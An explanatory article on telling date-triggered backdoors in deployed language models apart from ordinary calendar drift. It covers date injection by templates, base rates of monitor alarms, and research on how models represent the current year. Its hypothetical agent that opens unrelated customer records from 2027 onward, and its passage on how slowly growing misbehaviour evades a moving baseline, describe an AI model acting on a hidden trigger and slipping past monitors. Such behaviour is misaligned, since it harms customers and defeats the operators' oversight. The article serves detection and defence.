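# Telling date-triggered hidden behavior apart from benign calendar drift in deployed language models

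## How a deployed model learns what day it is

A language model generates text by repeatedly computing how likely each possible next token (a word, part of a word or digit) is, given the tokens so far, and adding one. Training sets the model's internal numbers, called weights. A deployed model, meaning one that an organization has put to work for users, runs on the same weights until someone replaces them, but its behavior can still change with the calendar. Calendar drift is unplanned change of this kind, and much of it comes from the way ordinary software feeds text to the model. Someone with access to training can also teach a model to behave well until the date it receives reaches a chosen point, and then to do something else. This planned change can look the same as calendar drift from outside.

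Suppose a retailer runs a model as an agent that can call software tools to look up orders, issue refunds and send emails. The agent works without trouble all autumn, but on 1 January it starts making tool calls that open customer records unrelated to the request it is handling. Someone may have planted this behavior and set it to begin in the new year, or something ordinary may have changed overnight. To find out which, the retailer first has to know how the agent could get information about the date.

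A model has no internal clock, so the date can affect its output only through the text it reads or what it learned in training. The most direct source is the stated date, which is the date written in the text the model reads, usually in the system prompt (the instructions that come before the user's message). The stated date may differ from the clock date, which is the real date on which a computer processes the request.

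The conversation also holds clues. A user mentions an election result, a folder contains files from last week, a search tool returns pages with dates on them. Deleting the stated date leaves all of these in place. And where the text gives no hint, there is a default year that comes from training. When a user asks a chat model outright for the year, it gives one within about a year of the point where its post-training data ends, as van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues found in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026). (Post-training is the later stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant.)

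The knowledge cutoff is the point after which a model's training data contains little or nothing. Developers usually publish it. For example, OpenAI's product page for one of its 2026 models, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists a cutoff of 30 April 2026. System prompts often state both the cutoff and the current date, and either can be wrong. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *`gpt-5.4` system prompt contains invalid cutoff of 2024-06*, users reported that GPT-5.4's hidden prompt gave a cutoff of June 2024, although one of them could get news from the model up to June 2025 without a web search.

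### From the clock to the prompt

Many chat templates insert a date into the text a model reads. A chat template is code that ships with a model and converts messages, each with a role such as user or assistant, into one continuous run of text. It also converts an agent's tool calls. Hugging Face's *Templates for Chat Models* explains that the company, which hosts openly available models, added chat templates to its software because different models expect different formats.

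The template of gpt-oss, a family of models that OpenAI lets anyone download, is a simple case. Carrigan's *Chat template cleanups + latest fixes* revises that template. The revised code starts the system prompt with a sentence that identifies the model as ChatGPT, followed by the fixed text "Knowledge cutoff: 2024-06". It then writes "Current date:" and adds the year, month and day from the computer's clock, using a function named strftime_now. A line about reasoning effort follows, and the developer's instructions and the user's message come after the system prompt.

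Suppose the retailer's agent runs on this model, and a customer sends the message "Where is my order?" on both 31 December 2026 and 1 January 2027. The third line of the prompt changes from "Current date: 2026-12-31" to "Current date: 2027-01-01", so the model receives a different prompt even though neither the customer nor the retailer changed any wording.

A model computes each new token from all the text before it, so the date in the prompt feeds into the whole reply. The effect is usually small but not zero. In *The Date You Didn't Set*, Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026) changed only the date, by one day, in prompts to six open models, and found that a median 4.3% of test items switched between correct and incorrect. Their prompts for consecutive days differed in exactly one token. The change to New Year's Day is larger, because the day, month and year all change at once.

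Five of the six templates that Zahran and colleagues examined take the date from the system clock. The sixth, for Meta's Llama 3.1, prints 26 July 2024 every day unless the surrounding software passes in another date. Meta's documentation shows a completed prompt with a cutoff of December 2023 on one line and "Today Date: 23 July 2024" on the next. If the retailer's agent ran on Llama 3.1 and nobody passed in a date, the date in its prompt would be the same on 31 December and 1 January, and the retailer could rule it out as the cause of the odd calls.

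A template that normally reads the clock can also get stuck on a fixed date. The one for Llama 3.2 falls back to 26 July 2024 when the software around it is too old to supply the time. Zahran and colleagues found that fallback date in a public leaderboard's records of a test run on 27 September 2024. A developer's own instructions can also remove the date accidentally. The templates for IBM's Granite and for Mistral Small put the date in a default system message, so a developer who writes a new system message replaces the date along with the rest of the default. Someone who wants to know what date an agent received therefore has to look at the finished prompt, because the model's name is not enough to tell.

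### Dates that a service adds

Many companies never handle a template because they rent access to a model through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another. The provider assembles the text on its own servers and can add a date there too. In August 2025 the programmer Simon Willison asked GPT-5 for the current date through the API and got the right answer, though the request contained no date. With an added system prompt asking for French, the model gave the same date in French. Willison (2025), in *GPT-5 has a hidden system prompt*, concluded that OpenAI was sending the date in its own prompt, which a customer's system prompt did not override.

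OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.5* now recommends that developers leave the current date out of their instructions, because the model already has it in UTC, the international reference time. A new UTC day begins at four in the afternoon in California during winter, so a California shop whose agent depends on a UTC date could see the trouble start on the afternoon of 31 December. A date supplied by a template on the shop's own computer would normally change at local midnight. The hour at which the retailer's odd calls began is therefore evidence about which date, if any, the agent was responding to.

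A date from the service can also contradict one from the customer. A developer described such a case in the February 2026 forum thread *OpenAI injecting a date into the prompt breaks evaluations*. The developer was testing a scheduling agent on search results from a single day, which the agent had to treat as today. In a simplified version of the test, the developer's prompt told four models to behave as though the date were 6 February 2026. GPT-5.2 and two Gemini 3 models from Google gave that date when asked. GPT-5 mini gave 12 February and explained that the system message carried that date and took priority. This was one informal trial, but it shows that writing a date into a prompt does not guarantee that the model will use it.

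Consumer apps have their own system prompts. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), the Indonesian edition of the company's English-language prompt page, includes a slot named currentDateTime in the version of 9 November 2026. The same passage gives the model's reliable knowledge cutoff as the end of May 2026 and instructs it to answer as a well-informed person from that month would if talking to someone from the current date. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, updates to these prompts do not apply to its API, and some chats, including those with web search on, use unpublished versions. An engineer who tries to reproduce an app fault through the API may therefore send the model a different text.

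### Hidden behavior and the alarms for it

A backdoor is unwanted behavior (the payload) that someone has trained a model to show only under a particular condition (the trigger). For the retailer's agent, the trigger might be any stated date in 2027, and the payload might be opening unrelated customer records. Until 2027, the agent would pass every test that used the current date. A trigger can also be a sign of the date, such as a headline in a search result, and correcting the system prompt would not remove that trigger. Research in 2024 showed that training can tie hidden behavior to the year in the prompt or to news from after the model's training.

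Companies look for this kind of trouble with monitors, which are programs that examine a model's inputs, outputs or internal activity and flag suspicious cases. A monitor's false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. Zahran and colleagues, for example, set monitors that read a model's internal activity to flag 1% of harmless prompts. At that rate, an agent that handled 50,000 harmless requests a day would set off 500 false alarms a day. A burst of alarms on 1 January is hard to interpret unless the operator knows how many to expect from a sound model when the date has just changed.

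### What could have happened on 1 January

At least six different causes fit the retailer's story.

- Someone planted a trigger. The new year, or news that came with it, met the condition, and the opening of stray records is the payload.
- The new date string shifted the agent's choices by accident. Nobody intended it, and another date might have shifted them in some other direction.
- The model treated the date as false. When Zahran and colleagues gave Llama 3.2 a date in 1963, for instance, it objected that the date was not valid before it answered. An agent that rejects the date it receives might make extra calls to check it, or handle real customers as though they were part of a test.
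- The service changed. Providers replace models, prompts and settings on their own schedule. Anthropic's app prompt for Claude Opus 5 listed Claude Fable 5.1 among the newest models on 30 October 2026 and Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and no user had to do anything for that text to change.
- A piece of software failed. Some date faults are obvious, like the one in *Can't run on Ollama*, where people who tried to run gpt-oss on their own machines got an error because the program lacked the function that fills in the date. Others are quiet. A misconfigured clock can send 1 January 1970, and a lookup tool with a bug in its handling of years can return the wrong customer's file.
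- Customers asked for different things. January brings returns, gift cards and questions about last year's orders, and some of those requests may give the agent a legitimate reason to open records that it rarely opened in autumn.

More than one of these causes can be present on the same morning. A new date string and a rejected date both act through the date stated in the prompt, and a planted trigger may too. Restoring "2026-12-31" to the prompt could therefore stop the odd calls in any of these three cases without showing which one was responsible. The effects of a replaced model, a broken lookup tool or a wave of gift-card questions would continue whatever date the prompt gives.

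The retailer would want the exact text the agent received on both days, but may well not have it. Even programs built for careful testing rarely keep such records. Zahran and colleagues checked eleven widely used evaluation tools and leaderboards, and none fixed the date by default or recorded it as a field in its results.

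## Why a date unseen in training is weak evidence of hidden behavior

The retailer's agent began opening stray records on the first day of a year that its training data did not cover. A planted trigger could be set to activate in such a year, and the agent's past behavior doesn't show how it will act then. The same is true of every deployed model, with or without a backdoor, so an alarm that responds to new dates is weak evidence of a backdoor.

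### Two rules that fit the same data

Suppose every training example for the agent is dated before 2027 and shows proper behavior. The examples fit the rules "behave well" and "behave well until 2027, then open stray records" equally well, because the two rules differ only from 1 January 2027 onward. Adding more examples from before 2027 would not help distinguish between them.

The philosopher Nelson Goodman made this point about evidence in general, using emeralds. He defined a thing as "grue" if someone examines it before some future time t and it is green, or if nobody examines it before t and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* explains that these emeralds support "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally. But if all emeralds are grue, an emerald first examined after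 t will be blue.

Whether a rule contains a date depends on the vocabulary used to state it. Goodman made this point in reply to the objection that "grue" is illegitimate because its definition mentions a time. "Grue" means green if examined before time t and otherwise blue, and "bleen" means blue if examined before t and otherwise green. In a language whose basic color words are "grue" and "bleen", "green" is the word whose definition needs a time, because it means grue if examined before t and otherwise bleen.

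Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, apply the puzzle to AI safety. They take any condition that holds throughout training and stops holding in deployment, and define "saferous" as safe while the condition holds and dangerous otherwise. Training a model on safe responses therefore equally trains it on saferous ones. "The stated date is before 2027" is one such condition.

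If there are n possible inputs and k possible outputs, and training covers m of the inputs, then k^(n−m) rules fit the training data perfectly. In a simplified case where the agent's only input is the month and its only output is proper or improper behavior, training on the 12 months of 2026 leaves 2^12, or 4,096, possible rules for the 24 months of 2026 and 2027. Exactly half of them, 2,048, produce proper behavior in January 2027, and the other half produce improper behavior.

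A developer can train against some date triggers by using future dates in training examples, because the stated date is only text. Examples that pair a 2027 date with proper behavior would contradict the rule "behave well until 2027" but would be consistent with "behave well until 2028", so the developer would have to cover every date on which the model might run. Even that would not address a trigger that depends on real headlines from 2027, which nobody can put into the training data in 2026.

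### How far a preference for simple rules helps

Few people would bet that emeralds first examined after some future date will be blue. Goodman explained this by entrenchment: people have made many past predictions with "green" and hardly any with "grue" (green if first examined before that date, otherwise blue), so they choose "green" when the evidence fits both equally well. Neural networks may have a similar bias. If training tends to settle on simple rules, it should favor "behave well" over "behave well until 2027", which has an extra clause.

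Small networks do prefer simple rules. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* that this preference is strong enough to offset the vastly greater number of complex rules. An earlier version of the paper, *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (2023), describes an experiment in which networks trained on 64 of 128 inputs, each labeled 0 or 1, and then labeled the other 64. About 2 × 10^19 labelings agree with any 64 training examples, and a learner that picked among them at random did no better than chance. The networks did better when the true labeling was simple. When the researchers chose starting weights that weakened the preference, performance on simple labelings dropped. Networks did poorly on very complex labelings whether their preference was strong or weak. These networks had ten layers of 40 units, so the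 result is only suggestive for a large language model.

Theory also suggests that a switch at an arbitrary moment is unlikely. Ebtekar and colleagues study an idealized predictor that combines the predictions of every possible computer program, giving shorter programs more weight. As a run of zeros gets longer, the predictor's probability that the next symbol is a one falls towards zero, because a program that prints zeros and then switches needs extra code to specify when to switch. The probability falls this way only if the predictor models past and future as a single sequence. If it models the future as a separate problem, with the past as background information, the probability of a one never falls below some fixed level.

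The extra code may also be short, since "after the end of the training data" takes only a few words and covers a model's entire deployment. Scorzato (2025), in *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction*, points out that someone can always invent a language in which an odd theory that fits the data is simple. At the extreme, a single new symbol can stand for the entire theory. Scorzato's remedy is to judge simplicity together with a list of directly measurable quantities, but 70 years after Goodman's book, no solution is widely accepted. For a language model, the practical question is which distinctions its training makes easy to learn, and the year could well be one of them.

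A clean model's behavior on a new date is still somewhat predictable. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that training constrains behavior in new situations. Agents learn to respond to relevant features of a situation, and a new situation often resembles old ones. A customer asking about an order on 1 January is nearly the same case as a customer asking on 31 December.

Training can produce an unwanted rule even if nobody planted it. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) gives the example of an agent that learns to solve mazes where every door is red. "Go to the door" and "go to something red" earn the same reward in these mazes, and neither rule is clearly simpler. Only a maze with a door of a different color would show which rule the agent had learned.

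The argument from simplicity fails when someone plants a trigger on purpose. The poisoned examples carry dates in 2027 and show the agent opening stray records, so "behave well" no longer fits the training data. The simplest rule that fits now includes the date, so the network's bias toward simple rules helps the attacker. In the calculation by Mingard and colleagues, which covers networks that fit all their training examples, a rule that contradicts even one example has a likelihood of zero, however simple it is.

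The retailer cannot see the poisoned examples, and its record of good behavior from the autumn fits both rules. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2022) discusses the view that each inductive inference rests on its own specific assumption about the world rather than on a general principle that nature is uniform. Here the assumption is that nobody slipped dated examples into the training set. Records of where the data came from are direct evidence about that assumption, while another month of good behavior in 2026 adds almost nothing.

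### What an alarm is worth

An alarm is useful to the extent that it goes off more often for backdoored models than for clean ones. The likelihood ratio measures this as the probability of an alarm if the model has a trigger, divided by the probability of an alarm if it does not. Multiplying the odds of a trigger before the alarm by this ratio gives the odds after it.

An alarm that fires on every date after the training cutoff will fire throughout ordinary deployed use, because developers gather training data before they release a model. Even the fixed date in Llama 3.1's template falls about seven months after that model's stated cutoff. The alarm fires with probability 1 whether or not the model is backdoored, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the alarm doesn't change the odds that the model is backdoored.

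A better alarm would flag models whose behavior changes when the year changes. Suppose, for illustration, that 1 deployed model in 10,000 has a date trigger, and that the alarm flags 99% of these models but also the 5% of clean models whose behavior shifts for benign reasons. Among a million models, it would flag 99 of the 100 with triggers and 49,995 of the 999,900 without. About 0.2% of the 50,094 alarms, or 1 in 506, would be correct.

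The likelihood ratio here is 0.99 divided by 0.05, or 19.8. An alarm therefore multiplies the odds of a trigger by about twenty, but the odds started so low that they remain low. People tend to look at an alarm's accuracy and forget the starting rate, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy. In 2000 Stefan Axelsson showed how much this matters for software that detects intruders on computer networks. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) finds that most detectors that do not rely on known attack signatures still have false-alarm rates of around 1 in 100, with rare exceptions near 1 in 1,000.

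The table below varies the false-alarm rate and the starting rate. The alarm in the top row fires on every model, and those in the other rows catch 99% of triggers.

| Clean models flagged | Likelihood ratio | Real alarms if 1 model in 10,000 has a trigger | Real alarms if 1 in 100 has a trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 0.01% | 1% |
| 5% | 19.8 | 0.2% | 17% |
| 1% | 99 | 1% | 50% |
| 0.1% | 990 | 9% | 91% |
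| 0.01% | 9,900 | 50% | 99% |

The assumed rate of hidden behavior before any alarm matters as much as the alarm's accuracy. A retailer that downloaded its model from an unknown account might reasonably assume a rate nearer to 1 in 100 than a retailer that rents its model from a large provider would, but neither has a measured rate to use.

An alarm can be useful even when most of its alerts are false. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) describes a detector for malicious commands that produced far more false positives than its developers expected, which they attributed to the base-rate fallacy. They still advised against making it too strict, because they preferred having human analysts review the alerts to missing real attacks. In the illustration above, the alarm narrows the search from a million models to about 50,000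 and misses only one of the hundred that matter, which is worthwhile if the next check takes little effort.

A large number of alarms is weak evidence of hidden behavior. Every request on 1 January may carry the same new date, so one benign shift can set off thousands of alarms in the same model. Two different detectors also give little more evidence than one if both respond to the new date string.

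### The date and the gap move together

The date might matter in itself, or it might matter because it is a long way from the training data. These are different explanations, and a simple identity ties them together:

time since cutoff = stated date − knowledge cutoff

Suppose the retailer's model has a training cutoff at the end of June 2025. On 1 January 2027, the gap between the cutoff and the current date is 18 months. If the model's behavior changes that morning, the cause could be a hidden trigger tied to the date or benign drift tied to the gap. Changing the date stated in the prompt can't separate these explanations, because each date has exactly one gap from the model's cutoff. Changing the stated cutoff wouldn't help either, because the model's weights would still come from the same data.

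A tester can distinguish date-triggered hidden behavior from benign calendar drift by comparing the model with a second one trained the same way on data up to the end of June 2026. The tester doesn't have to wait until 2028 to do this, because a 2028 date can be put in the prompt now.

| Model | Gap on 1 January 2027 | Gap on 1 January 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Cutoff June 2025 | 18 months | 30 months |
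| Cutoff June 2026 | 6 months | 18 months |

If both models change when the stated date reaches 2027, the date is the likelier cause. The change could still come from a planted trigger, because both models may have learned from the same poisoned data. If the older model changes at 2027 and the newer one at 2028, the 18-month gap is the likelier cause. If only the older model changes, at 2027, and the newer one changes at neither date, the cause is probably something particular to the older model, which could be a planted trigger or a harmless quirk.

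Commercial models with different cutoffs usually also differ in size, training method and much else. Some research families come closer to what the comparison needs. *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* (2025) describes ChronoGPT, a family of yearly models, each built on the one before, so a trigger planted in an early version could carry over into later ones. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) describes versions trained to follow instructions. In a check on presidential elections, the version with a 1999 cutoff got the one question from before its cutoff right and all five later ones wrong, as a model without later data should. *SciTBERT* (2026) describes yearly models trained from scratch, so none is built on an earlier version, but each model's data still includes all the earlier years. SciTBERT models also analyze scientific text rather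 than chat or act as agents.

Comparing many models is further complicated by the cutoff's own effects, since a model with newer data may simply be better. Demographers have long faced the same problem with people. *An Assessment and Extension of the Mechanism-Based Approach* explains that they try to divide a trend among the effects of age (older people have weaker hearts), period (a war raises deaths in a given year) and birth cohort (a generation shares formative experiences). Birth year equals calendar year minus age, just as a model's cutoff equals the stated date minus the gap between the two.

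Because of this identity, we cannot tell from the data alone how much of a steady trend comes from the stated date, the cutoff, or the gap between them. If accuracy fell by one point for each month of the gap and nothing else affected it, the results would be the same as if accuracy fell by one point for each month of the stated date and rose by one point for each month that the cutoff moved later. Adding more models doesn't help, because the identity holds for all of them. Matsumoto (2025), in *Some simulations of age-period-cohort analysis applying Bayesian regularization*, tried three statistical methods that add assumptions to get around the problem. None recovered the true values when the simulation generated the steady and irregular parts of the effects at random.

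Matsumoto notes that the nonlinear parts of an effect are easy to separate. If models with several different training cutoffs all change abruptly at the same stated date, a steady effect of the gap between cutoff and stated date cannot explain the change. Such an effect can explain a gradual change over several months, and an attacker does not have to choose an abrupt trigger.

### Detectors that look for the unfamiliar

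An operator can check whether anything about a request looks unusual instead of checking the date. Security engineers have done this on computer networks for decades. Some of their tools match traffic against the signatures of known attacks and miss new ones. Anomaly detectors model normal traffic and flag departures from it. *Defending Retrieval-Augmented Intrusion Detection Against Knowledge Poisoning and Prompt Injection* (2026) notes that anomaly detection can catch new attacks but raises more false alarms, and that detectors trained on benchmark data rarely cope with the variety of real traffic.

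An anomaly detector for a language model can use activations, the numbers the network computes internally as it processes text. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) fitted detectors to activations recorded from several layers of a model as it processed trusted prompts. Such a detector scores each new prompt by how far its activations depart from those of the trusted prompts, and flags the prompt if the score passes a threshold.

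The method in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) instead measures how well trusted examples account for the model's behavior on a new input. It reached an AUROC of at least 0.98 on language models with several types of backdoor. AUROC is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen bad input above a randomly chosen normal one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Preliminary evidence suggests that the method also picks out unfamiliar inputs to image models. That breadth is useful in a general detector but a drawback here, because a clean model also receives an unfamiliar input when the year changes.

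A monitor with a high AUROC on one set of inputs can still raise many more false alarms on a new date. Suppose the scores of harmless requests follow a bell curve, and in December the retailer sets the threshold so that 1% of them exceed it. For an agent with 50,000 harmless requests a day, that is 500 false alarms. If the new date raises every harmless score by half a standard deviation, 3.4% will exceed the threshold, or about 1,700 a day. If it raises them by a full standard deviation, 9.2% will, or about 4,600 a day. How far real monitors' scores move has to be measured, but even a modest shift could produce more false alarms than an operator can handle.

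### Which days count as normal

A baseline of normal behavior fixed in October 2026 contains that month's dates, products and customer questions. Harmless requests differ from it more each month, so false alarms are likely to build up. If the retailer updates the baseline every day, it stays current, but the retailer might then count a real change in the model's behavior as normal.

Suppose the agent had never opened a stray record before 1 January, and from then on the share of requests in which it does so rises by 0.05 percentage points a day. The retailer's alarm goes off when a day's share is more than one percentage point above the average of the previous 30 days. That average lags the current share by 15.5 days' growth, or 0.775 points, so the alarm never goes off. After 100 days, the agent opens stray records in 5% of requests, or 2,500 of the 50,000 it handles each day. If the baseline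 had been fixed at zero, the same margin would have set off the alarm on day 21.

A refreshed baseline catches a sudden change, but only for a while. If the share jumped from zero to 5% on 1 January and stayed there, the alarm would sound for 24 days and then stop, because by then the 30-day average would have risen to 4%. An operator who had attributed the alarms to the new year might take their stopping as confirmation.

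Keeping both baselines helps because a fixed one can reveal slow growth that a moving one misses, but someone still has to decide which of the fixed baseline's many alarms to investigate. The retailer could also run its trusted prompts with 2027 dates in advance and add the results to the baseline. This should reduce false alarms at new year if the model is clean. If the model is backdoored, however, the baseline could end up including the triggered activity as normal behavior, unless someone first checks what the agent did in those runs.

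## How models represent the current year internally

The retailer could look for the cause of the trouble inside its agent by checking which activations change with the date. That would be easiest if the model stored the current year in one place. Van Adrichem and colleagues at Stanford University looked for such a place and found that language models have at least two representations of the current year. Models acquire them at different stages of training, and changing one often leaves the other unchanged.

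### The year in a model's verbs and the year in its answers

The first notion shows up in grammar. After the words "In 1960 there", a model should find "was" a likely next word, and after "In 2045 there" it should prefer "will" or "is". Somewhere in between, the preference flips. The Stanford group calls the year of the flip the associative current year. To find it, they put each year y into the prompt "In y there" and add up the probabilities of five possible next words:

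past(y) = p(was) + p(were)

future(y) = p(is) + p(are) + p(will)

associative current year = the first y for which past(y) < future(y)

Present and future verbs form one category because English often uses the present tense for both, as in "In 2025 there is an election scheduled". The five words account for over 90% of the probability on average in each of the 13 models the group tested this way.

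Suppose that after "In 2023 there", a model gives "was" a probability of 0.40 and "were" 0.15, for a past-tense total of 0.55. It gives "is" 0.14, "are" 0.11 and "will" 0.12, for a present and future total of 0.37. After "In 2024 there", the past-tense total is 0.38 and the present and future total is 0.53. If the past-tense total is also higher for every year before 2023, the model's associative current year is 2024.

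The declarative current year is the year a model gives when asked. The group gives the model ten prompts, such as "As of today, what is the year?", takes the most likely answer to each, and rounds the average to a whole year. Nine answers of 2023 and one of 2024 would average 2023.1, which rounds to a declarative year of 2023.

The associative year does not depend much on wording. The group got a similar shift from six other templates, and from twelve sentences in which the verb comes before the year, such as "The mood was celebratory in 2023". Questions about facts worked much worse. The group asked OLMo 2, an open family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, for the latest instance of 18 recurring things, such as the most recent host of the World Cup. The base versions, which have had no post-training, gave an answer that was current at their 2023 cutoff only 4% of the time and a real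 but outdated answer 81% of the time.

### Estimating a cutoff from behavior

The tense of a model's verbs gives a fairly good estimate of where its training data ends. Across the 13 base models, the associative year differed from the training cutoff by an average of 0.85 years, or about ten months. Adding a month to the year in the prompt reduced the average error to 0.75 years. Over half of the remaining error came from one model, OLMo2-7B, whose verbs switched tense only at January 2029 although its data ends in December 2023. Without it, the average error would have been under five months.

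An older method uses perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text. *Dated Data* (2024) compares a model's perplexity on versions of Wikipedia from different months and takes the month with the lowest value as the effective cutoff. On the same 13 models, this method's estimates were off by 2.71 years on average. The two methods were about equally accurate on the five models with a 2020 cutoff, where the perplexity estimate was always six months early. On the other eight, it was early by about four years on average, probably because newer training sets combine many copies of the web, some of them old. *Dated Data* found effective cutoffs that leaned towards April 2019, the date of the web crawl behind a data set called C4.

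Both methods need the probabilities that a model assigns to words. Someone who can only send questions can instead ask about dated events and see where the right answers stop. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) tested a range of models on 1,713 questions about news from 2021 to 2025 and used an algorithm to find the dates at which their scores dropped. The score of xAI's Grok-4 dropped in late 2024, close to its published cutoff of November 2024, but the model gave November 2023 when asked for its cutoff. The larger gpt-oss model's score dropped in September 2023, although OpenAI's declared cutoff was July 2024 and the model gave September 2021. The score of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 dropped twice, in February 2023 and December 2024. The second drop is close to its published cutoff, and the first may mark the end of an earlier phase of training.

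A model may not have a single cutoff, because different kinds of knowledge can end at different times. Meta gives Llama 3.3's cutoff as December 2023, and the news questions put it at October 2023. But *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that the 70-billion-parameter version did no better than chance on US financial facts from after mid-2021, such as monthly inflation and share prices. The model still claimed to know such facts for dates up to early 2023.

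Published cutoffs can be wrong in either direction. In *HindsightBench* (2026), models' measured knowledge stopped as much as eight months before the cutoff their vendors reported. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that a model's knowledge can also extend a few months past the stated cutoff, and recommends treating only the release date as a strict upper limit. The retailer should therefore allow for an error of several months when estimating how far 1 January is from its agent's training data.

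*Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) provides evidence on whether a change follows the calendar or the distance from the training data. It reports how well models forecast events that had already happened. GPT-5.1's error jumped for events after September 2024, and DeepSeek-V3.2's for events after January 2025, in each case at the model's own cutoff. Human forecasters found the earlier and later questions about equally hard, so the calendar does not explain the jumps. These results concern the date of the event in the question, and changing the date stated in a prompt may have a different effect.

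### A single direction for past and future

Van Adrichem and colleagues studied the activations of OLMo2-7B to find out how a model uses a year to choose a verb. The model processes text in layers, and each layer has a long list of activations for each token. A one-dimensional subspace is a single direction in the space of all such lists, and moving along it changes many activations at once in fixed proportions.

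The group tested candidate directions with interchange interventions, which work as follows:

1. Run the model on a base prompt, such as "In 1960, there", for which it predicts a past verb.
2. Run it on a source prompt, such as "In 2045, there", for which it predicts a present or future verb.
3. Run the base prompt again, but at one layer and one token, replace the activations' position along the chosen direction with the position from the source run. Leave everything else alone.
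4. Check whether the model now predicts the source prompt's tense.

If the swap reliably changes "was" to "will" or "is", the direction carries information that the model uses to choose the tense. This is stronger evidence than a correlation between activations and years, because the experimenter changes the activations and observes the effect.

A training procedure called distributed alignment search found the direction for which these swaps worked best. It used 20,480 pairs of prompts with years between 1000 and 4000, and the group tested the result on 1,024 other pairs. The search found a working direction at layers 4 to 22, on the last token of the year. A random direction succeeded in 14% of cases, the share of pairs whose two prompts called for the same tense anyway. The search failed on a copy of the network with random weights, so the result depends on something the model learned.

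The group also ran knockouts, which set part of the network's computation to zero and measure what changes. Each knockout covered five neighboring layers at one token, and the group tested 70 prompts. Tense changed most when they knocked out the early layers at the year's tokens or the later layers at the prompt's final token. This is consistent with the model looking up a tense from the year and then carrying it to the final token, where it picks the next word. Models seem to recall facts in a similar way, such as when completing "The capital of France is".

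Models learn the link between years and tenses from ordinary text. OLMo 2's developers trained it first on a large collection of web pages and then on a smaller, better one. The associative year of the 1-billion-parameter version was 2021 after the first stage and 2023 after the second. Counting the verbs that followed "In [year] there" in samples of the two data sets gave 2020 and 2024.

### The declarative year comes from fine-tuning

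At the end of its main training, OLMo2-1B still had no settled answer to what year it is. Its answers to the ten requests averaged 2011, with a standard deviation of 15 years, and it gave its preferred year a probability of only about 6%. The next step was supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example requests and good responses. Afterwards, the model answered 2023 to every request, with an average probability of 60%.

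Fine-tuning could have this effect by teaching the model to answer questions or by showing it many mentions of a particular year. Van Adrichem and colleagues tested these explanations by fine-tuning the model again on altered data. They first dropped every example that contained a number of 1,000 or more, which removed 24% of the data, and the model consistently answered 2021. They then kept all the examples but shifted every year by a fixed amount, and the model's answer shifted by about the same amount. Learning to answer questions therefore makes the model give one year consistently, and the years in the examples largely determine which one.

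The group ran knockouts on OLMo2-7B with four prompts ("What is the current year?", "What is the date today?", "Current year:" and "Date today:") and found no consistent pathway for the declarative year. The most influential token was often the first one in the prompt, even when it had nothing to do with time, probably because language models tend to direct a lot of attention to the first token whatever it is. The other influential tokens and layers varied with the wording.

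This evidence is weaker than the result for verbs because the group tested the declarative year only with knockouts, which are cruder than interchange interventions, and in only one model. There could be a shared pathway that knockouts do not reveal.

### Attempts to change the year

If a model had a single internal representation of the current year, changing it would affect every output that depends on the year. Van Adrichem and colleagues tried three ways of changing the current year in versions of OLMo2-1B.

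The simplest method was a system prompt that said "The current year is" followed by a target year. They tested all 351 years from 1900 to 2250 on a model they had fine-tuned with a prompt of this kind. The declarative year matched the target in 332 cases (94.6%) and the associative year in 6 (1.7%). The associative year stayed between 2019 and 2030 for every target. In a version of the model without this fine-tuning, the declarative year matched in only 50.7% of cases and the associative year in 1.4%.

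The second way was the fine-tuning on shifted years. The third was weight editing, which alters a small part of a network so that the model completes a given prompt differently. The group made separate sets of edits to change the declarative year and the associative year. Each cell in the table below gives the declarative year, then the associative year.

| Target year | System prompt | Fine-tuning on shifted years | Edit for the declarative year | Edit for the associative year |
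|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 1988 / 2022 | 1988 / 2020 | 1988 / 2023 | 2023 / 1988 |
| 2029 | 2029 / 2029 | 2030 / 2029 | 2029 / 2022 | 2023 / 2029 |
| 2041 | 2041 / 2024 | 2041 / 2040 | 2041 / 2020 | 2023 / 2041 |
| 2058 | 2058 / 2030 | 2058 / 2050 | 2058 / 2022 | 2023 / 2060 |
| 2223 | 2223 / 2023 | 2223 / 2022 | 2223 / 2020 | 2022 / 2223 |

Each edit changed the year it was meant to change but had little effect on the other. Fine-tuning on shifted years came closest to changing both, but only when the target was up to a couple of decades after the original year.

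Results for other models are much less clear-cut. The group repeated the system-prompt test on nine models from Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 families, and on OLMo2-7B. The percentages show how often each year matched the target exactly.

| Model | Declarative year | Associative year |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-7B | 100% | 15.7% |
| Gemma3-1B | 28.8% | 1.4% |
| Gemma3-4B | 23.1% | 39.9% |
| Gemma3-12B | 98.6% | 31.1% |
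| Gemma3-27B | 29.6% | 25.6% |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 57.0% | 0.3% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 34.5% | 36.2% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 100% | 0.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 100% | 1.1% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 100% | 53.3% |

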